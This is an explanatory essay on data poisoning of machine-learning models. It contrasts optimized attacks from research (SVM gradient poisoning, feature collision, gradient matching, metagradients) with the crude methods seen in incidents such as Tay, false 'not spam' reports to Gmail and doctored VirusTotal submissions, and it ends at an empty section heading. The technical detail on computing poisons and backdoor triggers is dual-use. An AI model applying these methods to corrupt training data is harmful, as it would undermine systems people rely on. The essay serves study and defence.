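# Optimized data poisoning in research and the methods real attackers use

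## What data poisoning is and what the dispute is about

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning model's training data. An attacker adds or alters examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In much of the academic work, researchers compute the harmful examples mathematically and assume that the attacker knows a great deal about the victim's model. Critics, many of them from industry, object that real attackers use crude, inexpensive methods and know very little about the systems they attack. If the critics are right, a good part of the research describes attackers whom few defenders will face.

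### A spam filter that learns from reports

An email provider might retrain its spam filter every week on messages that users have marked as spam or legitimate. Those messages and their labels are the training data. The model is the rule that the filter applies to new mail. A simple model has one number, called a weight, for each word. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and converts the sum into a probability p that the message is spam.

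Training adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. A common choice is −log p for a message labelled spam and −log(1 − p) for a message labelled legitimate. Suppose the filter gives a message p = 0.1 and the user reports it as spam. The loss is then about 2.3; if the user had marked the message legitimate, it would have been about 0.1. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The slope for a word in the message is p − 1 if the label is spam and p if the label is legitimate. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction opposite to its slope. Here the slope is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so the weight of every word in the reported message increases in proportion to 0.9.

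An attacker can exploit this without doing any of the arithmetic. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a dishonest competitor who floods a customer with spam that also contains a rival supplier's name. The filter learns to associate the name with spam and sends the supplier's genuine promotions to the spam folder. If the filter is of the kind just described, the provider computes the gradients every week as part of ordinary training.

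An attacker who optimizes uses a different gradient, which measures how the filter's later errors change with the content of a poison message. The poison affects the filter only through retraining, so to calculate this gradient the attacker must know or imitate the rest of the training data and the way the filter learns. Most of the dispute stems from this requirement.

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tried the crude approach on SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns by counting the messages that contain each word. A word's raw score is the share of spam messages that contain it, divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The experimenters let the attacker write the body of an email but not its header, and assumed the victim would always label the attack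 mail as spam. Their "dictionary attack" put an entire English dictionary, 98,568 words, into each message.

In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that occurs in 50 of the legitimate messages and no spam has a raw score of 0. Adding 101 dictionary messages raises that score to about 0.66, or to about 0.95 if the word occurred in only five legitimate messages. Nelson and colleagues found that adding 101 attack messages to 10,000 others reduced accuracy so much that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter.

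That is 1% of the messages, but counting messages understates the size of the attack. At 2%, the attack emails contained seven times as many words as the whole original dataset.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) defines knowledge as what the attacker has access to or knows about, such as the training data or the model's weights, and capability as what the attacker can alter. In poisoning, the most important capability is the poison budget, the number or share of training examples the attacker controls.

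Poisoners have three main goals. An availability attack, which Cinà and colleagues call "indiscriminate", lowers the model's accuracy in general, as the dictionary attack does. If a filter hides enough legitimate mail, people switch it off. A targeted attack changes the output only on chosen inputs. For example, a contractor might want a filter to hide one rival's bid but deliver the rest of the mail as usual. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that such attacks leave no trace in the overall data distribution, so checking overall accuracy is a poor way to find them.

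The third goal is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A spammer might train the filter to treat any message with a certain odd phrase as legitimate, and later put the phrase into every advertisement. An attacker whose messages always enter the training set as spam can make the filter hide good mail, but to get bad mail through, the attacker also needs messages labelled legitimate, which in the running example means accounts that click "not spam".

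Anyone who reads the messages can see that these labels are false. A clean-label poison is harder to spot because its label looks correct to a human checker and the harm lies in the content. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, notes that such examples pass inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, classifies attackers by how much they know. A "white-box" attacker knows the model's architecture, its parameters and the training data, a "black-box" attacker has no direct access to any of these, and a "grey-box" attacker falls in between. An attacker without access can still train a surrogate model on similar data, as a stand-in for the victim's model, and use it to compute the poison.

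Two other kinds of manipulation resemble poisoning but leave the model unchanged. Evasion changes an input to fool a model that has already finished training, as when a spammer misspells a product's name to get past the filter. Retrieval-time manipulation plants content that a deployed system finds and repeats when it searches. For example, if the email provider adds an assistant that searches the inbox to answer questions, an attacker can send a message with a false delivery address for the assistant to quote. Once the user deletes that message, the assistant can no longer find it. A poisoned filter, however, keeps its bad weights after the attack mail is gone, until somebody retrains it on clean data.

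Some of the best-known statements about what real attackers do concern evasion, so they are relevant to poisoning only by analogy. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), for instance, repeats the observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detection.

### Too much data, too much knowledge

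Grosse and colleagues write that research is often "too generous with the attacker". The complaint contains two charges, and they need separate names.

The criticism about data is that researchers assume the attacker controls more training data than an outsider could get. Grosse and colleagues took 16 poisoning papers from an earlier survey, which dealt mostly with image recognition, and found that 13 of them altered between 10 and 30% of the training data and the other three altered more. To control 10% of the data for a spam filter that retrains on a million reports, an attacker would have to submit 100,000 of them. Cinà and colleagues, who work on poisoning themselves, single out an attack that requires control of the entire training set.

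The strength of the charge depends on the application. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) defends large poison budgets by arguing that training data often comes from sensors and networked industrial equipment, which an intruder can compromise. This is a reasonable account of how poisoned data could reach a model, but it does not show how often attackers have done this.

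One criticism is that researchers assume attackers know things that victims keep private. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, an early example of optimized poisoning against a standard type of classifier, assumed that the attacker knows the training data and called this "generally, an unrealistic assumption". They suggested that a real attacker could use a surrogate dataset instead. More recent work sometimes assumes more knowledge. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows the training data, the architecture, the training settings and the value of every parameter at every step of training. Nobody outside the victim's organization is likely to know all that, though a generous assumption is more natural in this paper because its purpose is certification.

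*Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) assumes an attacker who can alter a chosen fraction of a public dataset but has no access to the victim's architecture, training procedure or finished model. Whether this is realistic depends almost entirely on the size of that fraction.

The charges are also in tension, because a poison is often optimized so that the attack needs less data. Cinà and colleagues explain that in availability attacks, an attacker who only flips labels must control many training examples. Adding computed noise to the examples as well lets the attacker do the same damage with fewer flips. But computing that noise against modern models takes a lot of processing, and the noise is designed to raise the test error of a particular victim model, so the attacker must know or approximate that model.

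The same trade-off appears in the spam filter attack, which uses no gradients. Nelson and colleagues describe the attacker's knowledge as the probability that each word will appear in the victim's next legitimate email. The attacker wants the attack message that gives that email the highest expected spam score. In SpamBayes, adding a word to the attack never changes another word's score, and raising a word's score never lowers a message's score. Adding words therefore never weakens the attack, so an attacker who knows nothing about the email should include every possible word, which in practice means a dictionary. An attacker who knows the exact email can do equally well with only the words in it.

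In experiments with this "focused" attack on 20 target emails, an attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words changed the classification of 60% of the targets. The attack used fewer words per message but still required many messages. Those trials used 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000.

The trade-off also doesn't always hold. Cinà and colleagues describe a simple backdoor in which the attacker puts a visible mark, such as a yellow sticker, on a small percentage of the training images and changes their labels. This requires almost no knowledge of the target model and little computation, but attackers who want an invisible trigger must still solve a demanding optimization problem.

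So a finding about attackers may support either side, depending on which criticism it concerns. If outsiders can reach only a small part of the training data, mass label-flipping becomes harder and optimization becomes more attractive, provided that the attacker knows enough to do it. If outsiders know nothing useful about the model, they have no basis for optimization, however much data they control. A critic who makes both criticisms is describing an attacker with little data and little knowledge. The question is then how much damage that attacker can do with crude methods and a small amount of poisoned data.

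### Where the critique came from

The critique began with research on evasion, in which an attacker designs inputs, called adversarial examples, to make a model err. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined papers on defences against such inputs. In well over fifty of these papers, the attacker receives a random image that the model classifies correctly and may change it only by a tiny amount. Gilmer and colleagues called such settings "abstract, toy games" and asked what an actual attacker would want, know and be able to do. They looked for a real product that an attacker could attack only with an undetectable change, and found no compelling case. In their best-known example, researchers had subtly altered stop signs to fool self-driving cars, but a vandal can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine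 learning and works every time.

They exempted some older security work, including work on spam, from the criticism and mentioned training-data poisoning only as a separate problem. But their question also applies to clean-label poisons, where one can ask whether anyone was going to inspect the label.

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also questioned whether the field's standard threat model applies to deployed systems. Hyrum Anderson, then at Microsoft, made the complaint from an industry perspective in February 2021, in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*. He observed that researchers had written more than 2,300 papers on attacks against machine learning in six years, yet almost 90% of the organizations in a recent survey said they were not equipped to protect their models. In his team's test attacks on Microsoft systems,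 ordinary measures such as access control remained the most important protection. This evidence is about how prepared defenders are and does not show how attackers work.

Nicholas Carlini of Google made the same complaint in his talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, where he urged fellow researchers to attack real systems under realistic threat models.

In July 2022 both camps met for a week at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. *Security of Machine Learning*, the official report by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, records a talk in which Antonio Cinà and Maura Pintor said that leading work on poisoning rests on "unrealistic assumptions" or does not scale to production systems. One working group looked for causes and found that real systems are closed and legally risky to test, and that a paper that breaks one may attract few citations, since the owner repairs the fault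 and later researchers have nothing to improve on. Another group argued that what matters in practice is whether an attacker can succeed without seeing inside the model and within a limited time or budget.

The seminar's most quoted line, "real attackers guess", does not appear in that report. It comes from the slides for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), a paper that grew out of the seminar. According to the slides, it was a recurring remark among some attendees from industry. Applied to poisoning, the remark restates the knowledge charge. It does not address the data charge, since an attacker who guesses may still own thousands of email accounts.

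Researchers who study the strongest attacker reply that a defence should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. Cinà and colleagues would count that ignorance only as an additional protection. These researchers think the worst case is worth working out even if no one has attempted it yet, because it shows the limit of what a defence can withstand.

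## How optimized poisons are computed and what the attacker must know

An attacker who wants the most damaging poison faces one optimization problem inside another. The victim solves the inner problem by training, that is, by looking for the parameters that give the lowest loss on the whole training set, poisons included. The attacker solves the outer problem by choosing the poisons, and can judge a choice only by the model that training then produces. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem. If D is the clean training data, P the poisons and θ the model's parameters, the attacker's task is:

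choose P to maximize A(θ(P)), where θ(P) is the θ that minimizes L(θ; D ∪ P)

Here L is the training loss and A is a score for how well the finished model serves the attacker. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, shows that the same formula covers all three attacker goals, with only A changing. For an availability attack, A is the model's loss on validation data, meaning clean examples kept out of training. For a targeted attack, A rises when the model gives the target the attacker's label and falls when the model makes mistakes elsewhere, since those might alert the victim. A backdoor attack uses the same score, but with inputs that carry the trigger in place of the target.

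The attacker also works within limits on P. A typical limit for images is that no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Papers call this cap ε.

### Why the attacker must differentiate through training

The attacker would like to improve the poisons the way training improves weights, by small steps along a gradient. But the poisons affect A only through the trained parameters, so the gradient is a product of two factors:

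dA/dP = dA/dθ × dθ/dP

Ordinary training computes gradients like dA/dθ at every step. The hard part is dθ/dP, which measures how the trained model would change if the attacker altered a poison slightly and the victim retrained from scratch.

For a very simple model, dθ/dP has a formula. Suppose the model is a single number, the average of 99 clean values and one poison. If the attacker raises the poison by 1, the average rises by 0.01, so dθ/dP is 0.01. A neural network has no such formula, and researchers have two ways of finding dθ/dP.

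One relies on the fact that at the end of training the slopes of the loss are all zero. They must be zero again after the victim retrains on a slightly different poison, and from this condition one can work out how far the parameters have moved:

dθ/dP = −H⁻¹C

C is how much each slope changes with the poison, and H, the Hessian, is how much each slope changes with each parameter. In the averaging model, with squared error as the loss, C is −2 and H is 200, which gives 0.01 again. For a network with ten million parameters, H has 100 trillion entries and needs about 400 terabytes at four bytes per entry. According to Cinà and colleagues, the time needed to compute and invert H grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so a model twice as large takes eight times as long. Some shortcuts avoid writing H out in full, but in 2022 they still considered the method too demanding for networks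 with millions of parameters.

The alternative is to treat training as one long calculation and differentiate all of it. Each training step depends on the one before, so a computer can store the intermediate results and then work backwards from the finished model to the poisons. Doing this naively for MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits, would mean storing terabytes of data, according to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). Each backward pass also yields only one gradient, so the attacker has to move the poisons a little, train again and repeat.

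Both calculations depend on details of training that the attacker must know. The Hessian depends on every training example and on the final parameters. The backward pass depends on the starting weights, the order of the data and the training program's settings. An attacker who has these wrong still gets a gradient, but for a different model than the one being attacked.

Availability attacks have a further difficulty because the attacker tries to raise the error on the same kind of data on which the victim is lowering it.

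### Support vector machines

A support vector machine, or SVM, separates two classes with a boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Most training examples have no effect on this boundary. It depends only on those that are on the margin or on the wrong side of it, which makes the exact gradient practical to compute. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, the matrix the attacker inverts has roughly one row for each example exactly on the margin.

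The attacker starts with the training data, the learning algorithm (here a support vector machine, or SVM) and a validation sample. They copy an example from one class, give it the other class's label, add it to the training data and train the SVM. Next they compute the direction that would raise the validation loss fastest and move the copied example a short way in that direction. They keep updating the SVM and moving the example until the loss hardly rises any more, which leaves them with a single example with a false label.

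In the main experiment, the classifier had to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1, after training on 100 images. One added image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20% in the example runs. For 7 and 1, the added image began as a 7 labelled "1", and the calculation straightened its lower stroke until it looked something like a 1.

The training set was tiny, so one image had far more influence than it would among a million. When the experimenters repeated the attack with several poisons and randomly chosen data, the results varied considerably between runs. The gradient is valid only while the same examples stay on the margin, so the attacker must take small steps. A poison that starts in the wrong place can lose all influence on the boundary, which stalls the search.

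*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey, lists the training data, the validation data and the hyperparameters (settings the victim chooses before training) as requirements for this attack. The validation data requirement is the easiest to meet, because the attacker can draw a fresh sample of the same kind of data.

For small models, researchers still solve the bilevel problem directly. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* does so for regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. The attack trains the model for a fixed number of steps, computes a gradient through those steps for the poisons' inputs and target values, adjusts the poisons, and repeats. It requires the model, the loss, the training data and a validation set.

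### Feature collision

Many developers build an image classifier by downloading a network that somebody else has trained on a large collection of pictures. They freeze every layer but the last and train that one on their own pictures. The frozen layers, called the feature extractor, turn each picture into a list of numbers, and the last layer draws a boundary between these lists.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked this arrangement. Because the extractor doesn't change, their attacker never has to differentiate through training. The ingredients are the extractor f, a target image t that the attacker wants misclassified, and a base image b from the class in which the target should end up. The attacker looks for the image x that minimizes

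‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term is the distance between x and the target in the extractor's feature space. The second is the distance between x and the base in pixels, weighted by β. The program alternates between a gradient step that moves x's features closer to the target's and a step that moves x back towards the base.

Suppose the target is an image of a particular fish and the base is an image of a dog. The finished poison looks like the dog, and an honest labeller will call it a dog, but its features are nearly those of the fish. When the victim trains the last layer, the decision boundary shifts to classify the poison as a dog, and the model then classifies the fish as a dog too.

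Shafahi and colleagues tested this with 900 dog images, 900 fish images and one poison. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different test image as the target. It succeeded every time, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. Shafahi and colleagues explain that a 100% success rate is not typical. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example, including the poison.

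This attacker doesn't need the victim's training data but must know the extractor's architecture and weights. The paper calls this assumption reasonable because developers often reuse a few well-known public networks. It is probably the most defensible of the strong knowledge assumptions in this literature, though it holds only if the victim keeps the downloaded layers unchanged.

The attack fails with a single poisoned image if the victim retrains every layer. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes with 50,000 for training, one doctored frog failed to get an airplane classified as a frog. Retraining changed the early layers so that the poison's features again resembled those of other frogs, while the airplane's features did not change. To keep the features of the poison and target similar, the experimenters blended a copy of the target at 30% opacity into 50 base images.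 With a bird as the target and dogs as the bases, this worked about 60% of the time.

Even that network started from pretrained weights. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) later tried the feature-collision formula on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, trained from random weights. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded 1.25% of the time.

### Gradient matching

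*Witches' Brew* proposes an attack that works even when the model is trained from scratch. The attacker looks for correctly labelled images that push the model's parameters in the same direction as the target would if it were in the training set with the wrong label. Adding the mislabelled target would teach the model the mistake without any need to optimize the poison, but a checker might notice the label.

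In the spam filter with one weight per word, any two spam messages with the same words push the weights in exactly the same direction, so an attacker can get a future email blocked just by sending spam that contains its words. With photographs, the attacker has to calculate which image will push the weights in the needed direction.

The attacker takes a network of the victim's architecture, already trained on clean data, and holds its parameters fixed. Let g be the gradient that the target produces with the attacker's label, and h the sum of the gradients that the poison images produce with their own, correct labels. The attacker adjusts the pixels of the poisons to minimize

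1 − (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The program takes 250 steps from each of eight random starts and keeps the best set of slightly altered pictures, all from the class the attacker wants the model to assign to the target.

Geiping and colleagues prove that if g and h stay aligned throughout the victim's training, and the training steps are small enough, every step also lowers the loss on the attacker's wrong label. But the program aligns the gradients at only one fixed set of parameters, and the victim's model passes through many others. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the poisons work at those other parameters, though experiments have found that they do.

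On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the attacker altered 0.05% of the training images by at most 8 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the poisoned data misclassified the target 80% of the time. Computing the poisoned images took less than four hours on one graphics processor. The same team estimated that MetaPoison, the previous attack to work on networks trained from scratch, would have taken over 500 days. MetaPoison approximates the bilevel gradient by repeatedly running a few training steps on each of 24 networks.

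The attack's success also depends on whether the victim randomly shifts, crops and flips images during training, as developers often do. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded every time when the victim made no such changes. When the victim made them and the attacker had not allowed for it, the success rate fell to 32.5%. It rose to 91.25% when the attacker included random shifts and flips in the calculation.

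Papers on gradient matching make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. *Witches' Brew* assumes the attacker knows the model's architecture but not the training procedure. *SAGE* assumes the attacker knows both, and Xu and colleagues assume the attacker also knows the whole clean training set. Success rates for gradient matching can therefore refer to attackers with rather different knowledge.

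Later work suggests that these success rates are less reliable than they seemed. Xu and colleagues tried to get each of 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10 misclassified as each of the nine other classes, again with 1% poison. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on average, but it worked every time in 59% of the cases and less than 40% of the time in 17%.

The attack failed mostly on pictures that a clean model classifies correctly throughout training and across runs. Its success rate on these pictures was as low as 47% for some classes, compared with 94% on pictures the model classifies inconsistently. Anyone with the clean model's weights can estimate the difficulty beforehand, for instance from the size of the single training step that would flip the prediction. This helps an attacker who can choose among many targets, but not one who needs a specific picture to be misclassified.

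### The requirements side by side

The table gives each attack in its basic form, before the attacker substitutes anything for missing knowledge.

| | Gradient attack on SVMs | Feature collision | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | All of it | None, apart from a base image to alter | The images to alter, and a network trained on clean data |
| Model | Learning algorithm and its settings | The exact feature extractor, including its weights | Architecture, but not the victim's weights |
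| Target input | None; a validation sample of the same kind of data | The exact image | The exact image |
| Control of labels | Yes, the poison's label is false | No | No |
| Compute | Small; a quick update of the SVM after each step | Small; up to 1,000 steps on one image when only the last layer is trained | Under four hours on one graphics processor for ImageNet |

Each newer attack removes a requirement but adds another. Feature collision doesn't require the training data or a false label, but the attacker must have the victim's feature extractor. Gradient matching doesn't require the victim's weights. Both neural network attacks require the exact target image, while the SVM attack doesn't because it is designed to lower overall accuracy.

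### What a surrogate can replace

Outsiders rarely have a copy of the victim's model, so they compute the poison on a surrogate model and hope it also works on the real one. Cinà and colleagues point out that most "black-box" poisoning works this way, and that the name is a little misleading because the attacker still partly knows the data or the model.

The attack succeeds more often when the attacker's model closely resembles the victim's. In one benchmark, Geiping and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to compute poisons for 1% of CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The attack succeeded 45% of the time against ResNet-18 models trained from different random weights, 36% against MobileNet-V2, which is a similar network, and 8% against VGG11, which is less similar.

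Using several surrogates can close some of this gap. When the attacker computed the poisons on six networks, two of each type, the rate for VGG11 rose to 35%, but VGG11 was then one of the surrogates. With this method, the attacker doesn't need to know which architecture the victim uses, but has to include it among the surrogates and train all six networks.

They also tested the attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on data a customer uploads and whose workings they could not see. They used a single target, poisoned 0.1% of ImageNet and allowed changes of up to 32 per pixel, four times the usual cap. The attacker's label was among the model's top five guesses in all five runs, but it came first in only one, the only run that counts as a success by the standard the paper applies elsewhere.

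Feature collision is more sensitive, because the poison relies on the particular numbers that one extractor produces. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) identifies this as the attacker's main obstacle and uses several surrogate extractors, so that the poison has to resemble the target in all of them. Extractors produce different numbers of values, on different scales, so the method rescales each distance to stop any one extractor from dominating. This improves the attacker's chances but doesn't solve the problem. Several years later, Xu and colleagues chose to study a fully informed attacker partly because surrogate versions of targeted attacks "suffer a severe performance drop".

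### Testing on the image the attack was built for

An attacker can use a surrogate for the data and the model, but not for the target image. In their survey, Cinà and colleagues object that feature collision and gradient matching both optimize the poison for one test image and then measure success on that same image. The SVM attack avoids this by computing the poison on validation data and reporting the error on separate test data. With the other two attacks, the poison is not guaranteed to work on a slightly different picture of the same object. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a camera, where light and surroundings change, so the attacker cannot know in advance exactly what picture the model will see.

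I would call this the most damaging of the survey's complaints, were it not for the cases it leaves untouched.

The objection applies to a scenario in *Witches' Brew* itself. An attacker wants a security system that classifies images of luggage to pass a particular bag. The attacker knows the bag but not the image the scanner will take of it.

The objection is weaker when the target is a file that reaches the model unchanged, such as a photograph the attacker plans to upload. But an attacker who controls the file can often alter it directly, which is evasion and requires no poisoning. Poisoning is therefore useful mainly for inputs that the attacker knows exactly but cannot change, such as a picture a rival has already published. This is a much narrower set than "any input the attacker chooses".

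A backdoor attacker need not know the test image in advance, but must be able to put the trigger on it. Some backdoor attacks also require less knowledge of the victim. Narcissus, one of the attacks that *SAGE* uses as a test in 2026, computes a single trigger for all images without any knowledge of the victim's training set. The camera is a difficulty for backdoors too, because its angle or the lighting might change the trigger. Cinà and colleagues found only a few backdoor studies that considered this.

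### The cost of exact gradients since 2022

In the survey, Cinà and colleagues also wrote that heuristics such as feature collision need little computation but fail when the victim trains the whole network, while the bilevel approach works better but needs too much computation. They suggested borrowing methods from hyperparameter optimization, where researchers also have to find settings whose effect shows only after training. They thought it unclear whether an availability attack could seriously harm a deep network in practice.

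Engstrom and colleagues did something close to this in 2025. They compute a "metagradient", the exact gradient of a finished model's performance with respect to any part of the training setup, including the data. To save memory, their program stores only a few checkpoints and recomputes the steps between them as needed. When it splits a 1,000-step run into ten segments, then keeps splitting each segment the same way, it stores about 30 intermediate states instead of 1,000 but runs through training about four times. They report that the method can handle models with billions of parameters.

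With standard training routines, exact gradients were often infinite or useless because a tiny change in the data could change the result erratically. The researchers had to modify the training routine so that its result changed more smoothly with the data. They then poisoned 2.5% of CIFAR-10 and reduced the model's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91%.

This answers much of the objection that optimized poisons take too much computation, at least for a small image dataset, and it makes availability attacks on deep networks look more feasible than they did in 2022. It does little for an attacker who doesn't know the details of the victim's training. The program can recompute a stretch of training only if every rerun repeats the original exactly, with the same data order and random choices. An outsider can ensure this in their own copy of the training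 process, but not in the victim's.

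## How recorded poisoning attempts were carried out

There are few published accounts of real poisoning attempts, and most don't show whether the bad data affected a model. There is often good evidence that somebody supplied bad data on purpose, but usually only the company that runs the system knows whether a model trained on that data and behaved differently as a result. Some incidents that catalogues of AI attacks list as poisoning may not have involved training at all.

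### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, with the persona of a good-natured young American woman. Anyone with an account could write to it. Within hours Tay was repeating racist and political remarks, and it eventually produced its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft deleted the worst tweets and then took Tay offline in less than 16 hours, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site.

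The attackers needed a Twitter account and some time. They didn't need to know how Tay worked internally, because they could try different messages and read the replies.

Some users told the chatbot Tay to repeat after them, and it did. This was not poisoning, because repeating a message doesn't change the model, so those tweets don't show that Tay had learned anything. The tweets Tay composed itself are better evidence of learning, but a chatbot can also take its tone from the current conversation without any change to the model.

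Microsoft's explanations do not establish whether training on users' messages caused Tay's offensive output. A spokesperson told eWeek that some users had made a coordinated effort to "abuse Tay's commenting skills". Peter Lee, a corporate vice president, wrote that the company had expected "to learn more and for the AI to get better and better" through contact with more people. Lee's statement suggests that Microsoft planned to train on conversations at some point, though perhaps not within the first 16 hours. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, nevertheless lists the incident as "Tay Poisoning". Because the cause of the output is unclear, Tay is a weaker example of training-time poisoning than its fame suggests.

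### False reports to Gmail

The attacks on Gmail's spam filter are a much clearer attempt to corrupt training data. According to Google's account in *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report large amounts of spam as "not spam" to skew the filter. Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

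In a filter with one weight per word, each report marking a spam message as legitimate lowers the weight of every word in that message, so with enough reports the filter lets through messages that use the spammer's usual vocabulary. The spammer needs to know that user reports end up in the training data, but doesn't need to know the weights or even the type of model.

Spammers need accounts to submit reports, and those accounts are probably their main cost. Bursztein mentions busy black-market forums that sell accounts and IP addresses, but he doesn't link these spammers to them.

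He gives no figures for the effect, but he recommends several defences. The simplest is to limit how many examples each user can contribute. With a limit of 20, a spammer who files 10,000 reports from ten accounts gets only 200 of them into the training data. A provider can also run the new filter alongside the old one on the same mail before releasing it, or refuse to release a filter that fails on a fixed set of known examples. Gmail combines several classifiers with a system that tracks reputation, so even a successful attack on one model might not get much spam delivered.

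Google has first-hand evidence of the attempts because it received the reports. There is no public evidence on whether any attempt worked, and a company whose filter had failed would have little reason to disclose it.

Bursztein also describes criminals who do optimize their attacks, but to evade detection. Underground services let them test a malicious file against all the antivirus products and alter it until none detects it. This trial and error uses no gradients, but it requires a result for each attempt. A poisoner has to wait until the victim retrains, and then can't easily tell which reports made a difference. That may be one reason even advanced spammers resort to submitting many reports.

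In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down the ranking of CNN's app. Bursztein also discusses this under data poisoning, but if an app store simply averages its ratings, the attack isn't poisoning in the strict sense, because there is no trained model to corrupt.

### Files sent to VirusTotal

VirusTotal collects data on suspicious files and shares it with security companies. If one company accepts another's verdict on a file without checking it, a false verdict can spread through the industry.

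In two tests, antivirus products flagged harmless files as malicious. In an experiment that the Moscow antivirus company Kaspersky Lab publicized in 2010, a German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies had declared all ten dangerous, according to a Reuters report quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Kaspersky's Russian competitor Dr.Web told KrebsOnSecurity that it had run a similar test. It sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were clean. Seven products flagged them at once, and a week later half of all the products did.

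These were demonstrations, run by people with a commercial interest in showing that rivals copied. They are still the best evidence among these cases that false input from outside changed what a security product did. The ten-file test required no knowledge of anyone's detection software.

*Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015), a Reuters article, reports two former employees' accusation that Kaspersky Lab had tried for years to trick products from Microsoft, AVG, Avast and others into treating harmless files as malicious. They said engineers would insert bad code into an important file found on many PCs and send the result to VirusTotal anonymously. Rival products would flag the doctored file and, if it looked enough like the original, might then flag the original too. The former employees said that some rivals' products had deleted or disabled important files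 on customers' machines.

TechCentral.ie's *Kaspersky denies faking anti-virus info to thwart rivals* (2015) quotes a company statement that it "has never conducted any secret campaign to trick competitors". Eugene Kaspersky, its chief executive, said his firm had itself been a victim of such attacks. Dr.Web's chief executive, Boris Sharov, also had doubts, arguing that a company that analyses every file itself would never fall for the trick. He criticized firms that lacked the staff and machines to do so. The only public evidence for the campaign comes from two anonymous sources.

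If their account is true, the method resembled feature collision but was done by hand. The doctored file did contain bad code, so the label "malicious" was correct, and the harm came from the file's resemblance to a clean one. System files also suit this kind of attack unusually well, because a given version is the same on every PC. The attacker can get an exact copy of the target but can't change the one on a customer's machine.

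The alleged campaign is also the only case here in which attackers studied the victim's software closely. The Daily Dot reports the former employees' claim that they spent "weeks or months at a time" reverse-engineering competitors' products. That takes more work than clicking "not spam", but a company that employs malware analysts could do it. Antivirus firms distribute their software to customers, so a rival can take it apart, but outsiders can't do the same with Gmail's filter because it runs on Google's own computers.

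A later incident, which PromptRiskDB dates to 2020, looks cruder. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023) reports that somebody had submitted many samples to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. All had the same compile time, and their code was 74 to 98% similar. The uploader had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one original into many variants. Some wouldn't run, but security products still classified them as the same ransomware.

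That may only mean that the products recognized familiar code, as they should. AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the incident under "ingest poisoning", but its entry doesn't compare any product before and after the uploads or identify the uploader or a motive. Someone testing detection software could have left the same traces.

A VirusTotal case counts as training-time poisoning only if a security company used the false verdict as a label to train a detection model. If the company only copied the verdict into a list of bad files, the attack corrupted that list but no training data. The published accounts don't distinguish between these two uses.

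### The Pravda network

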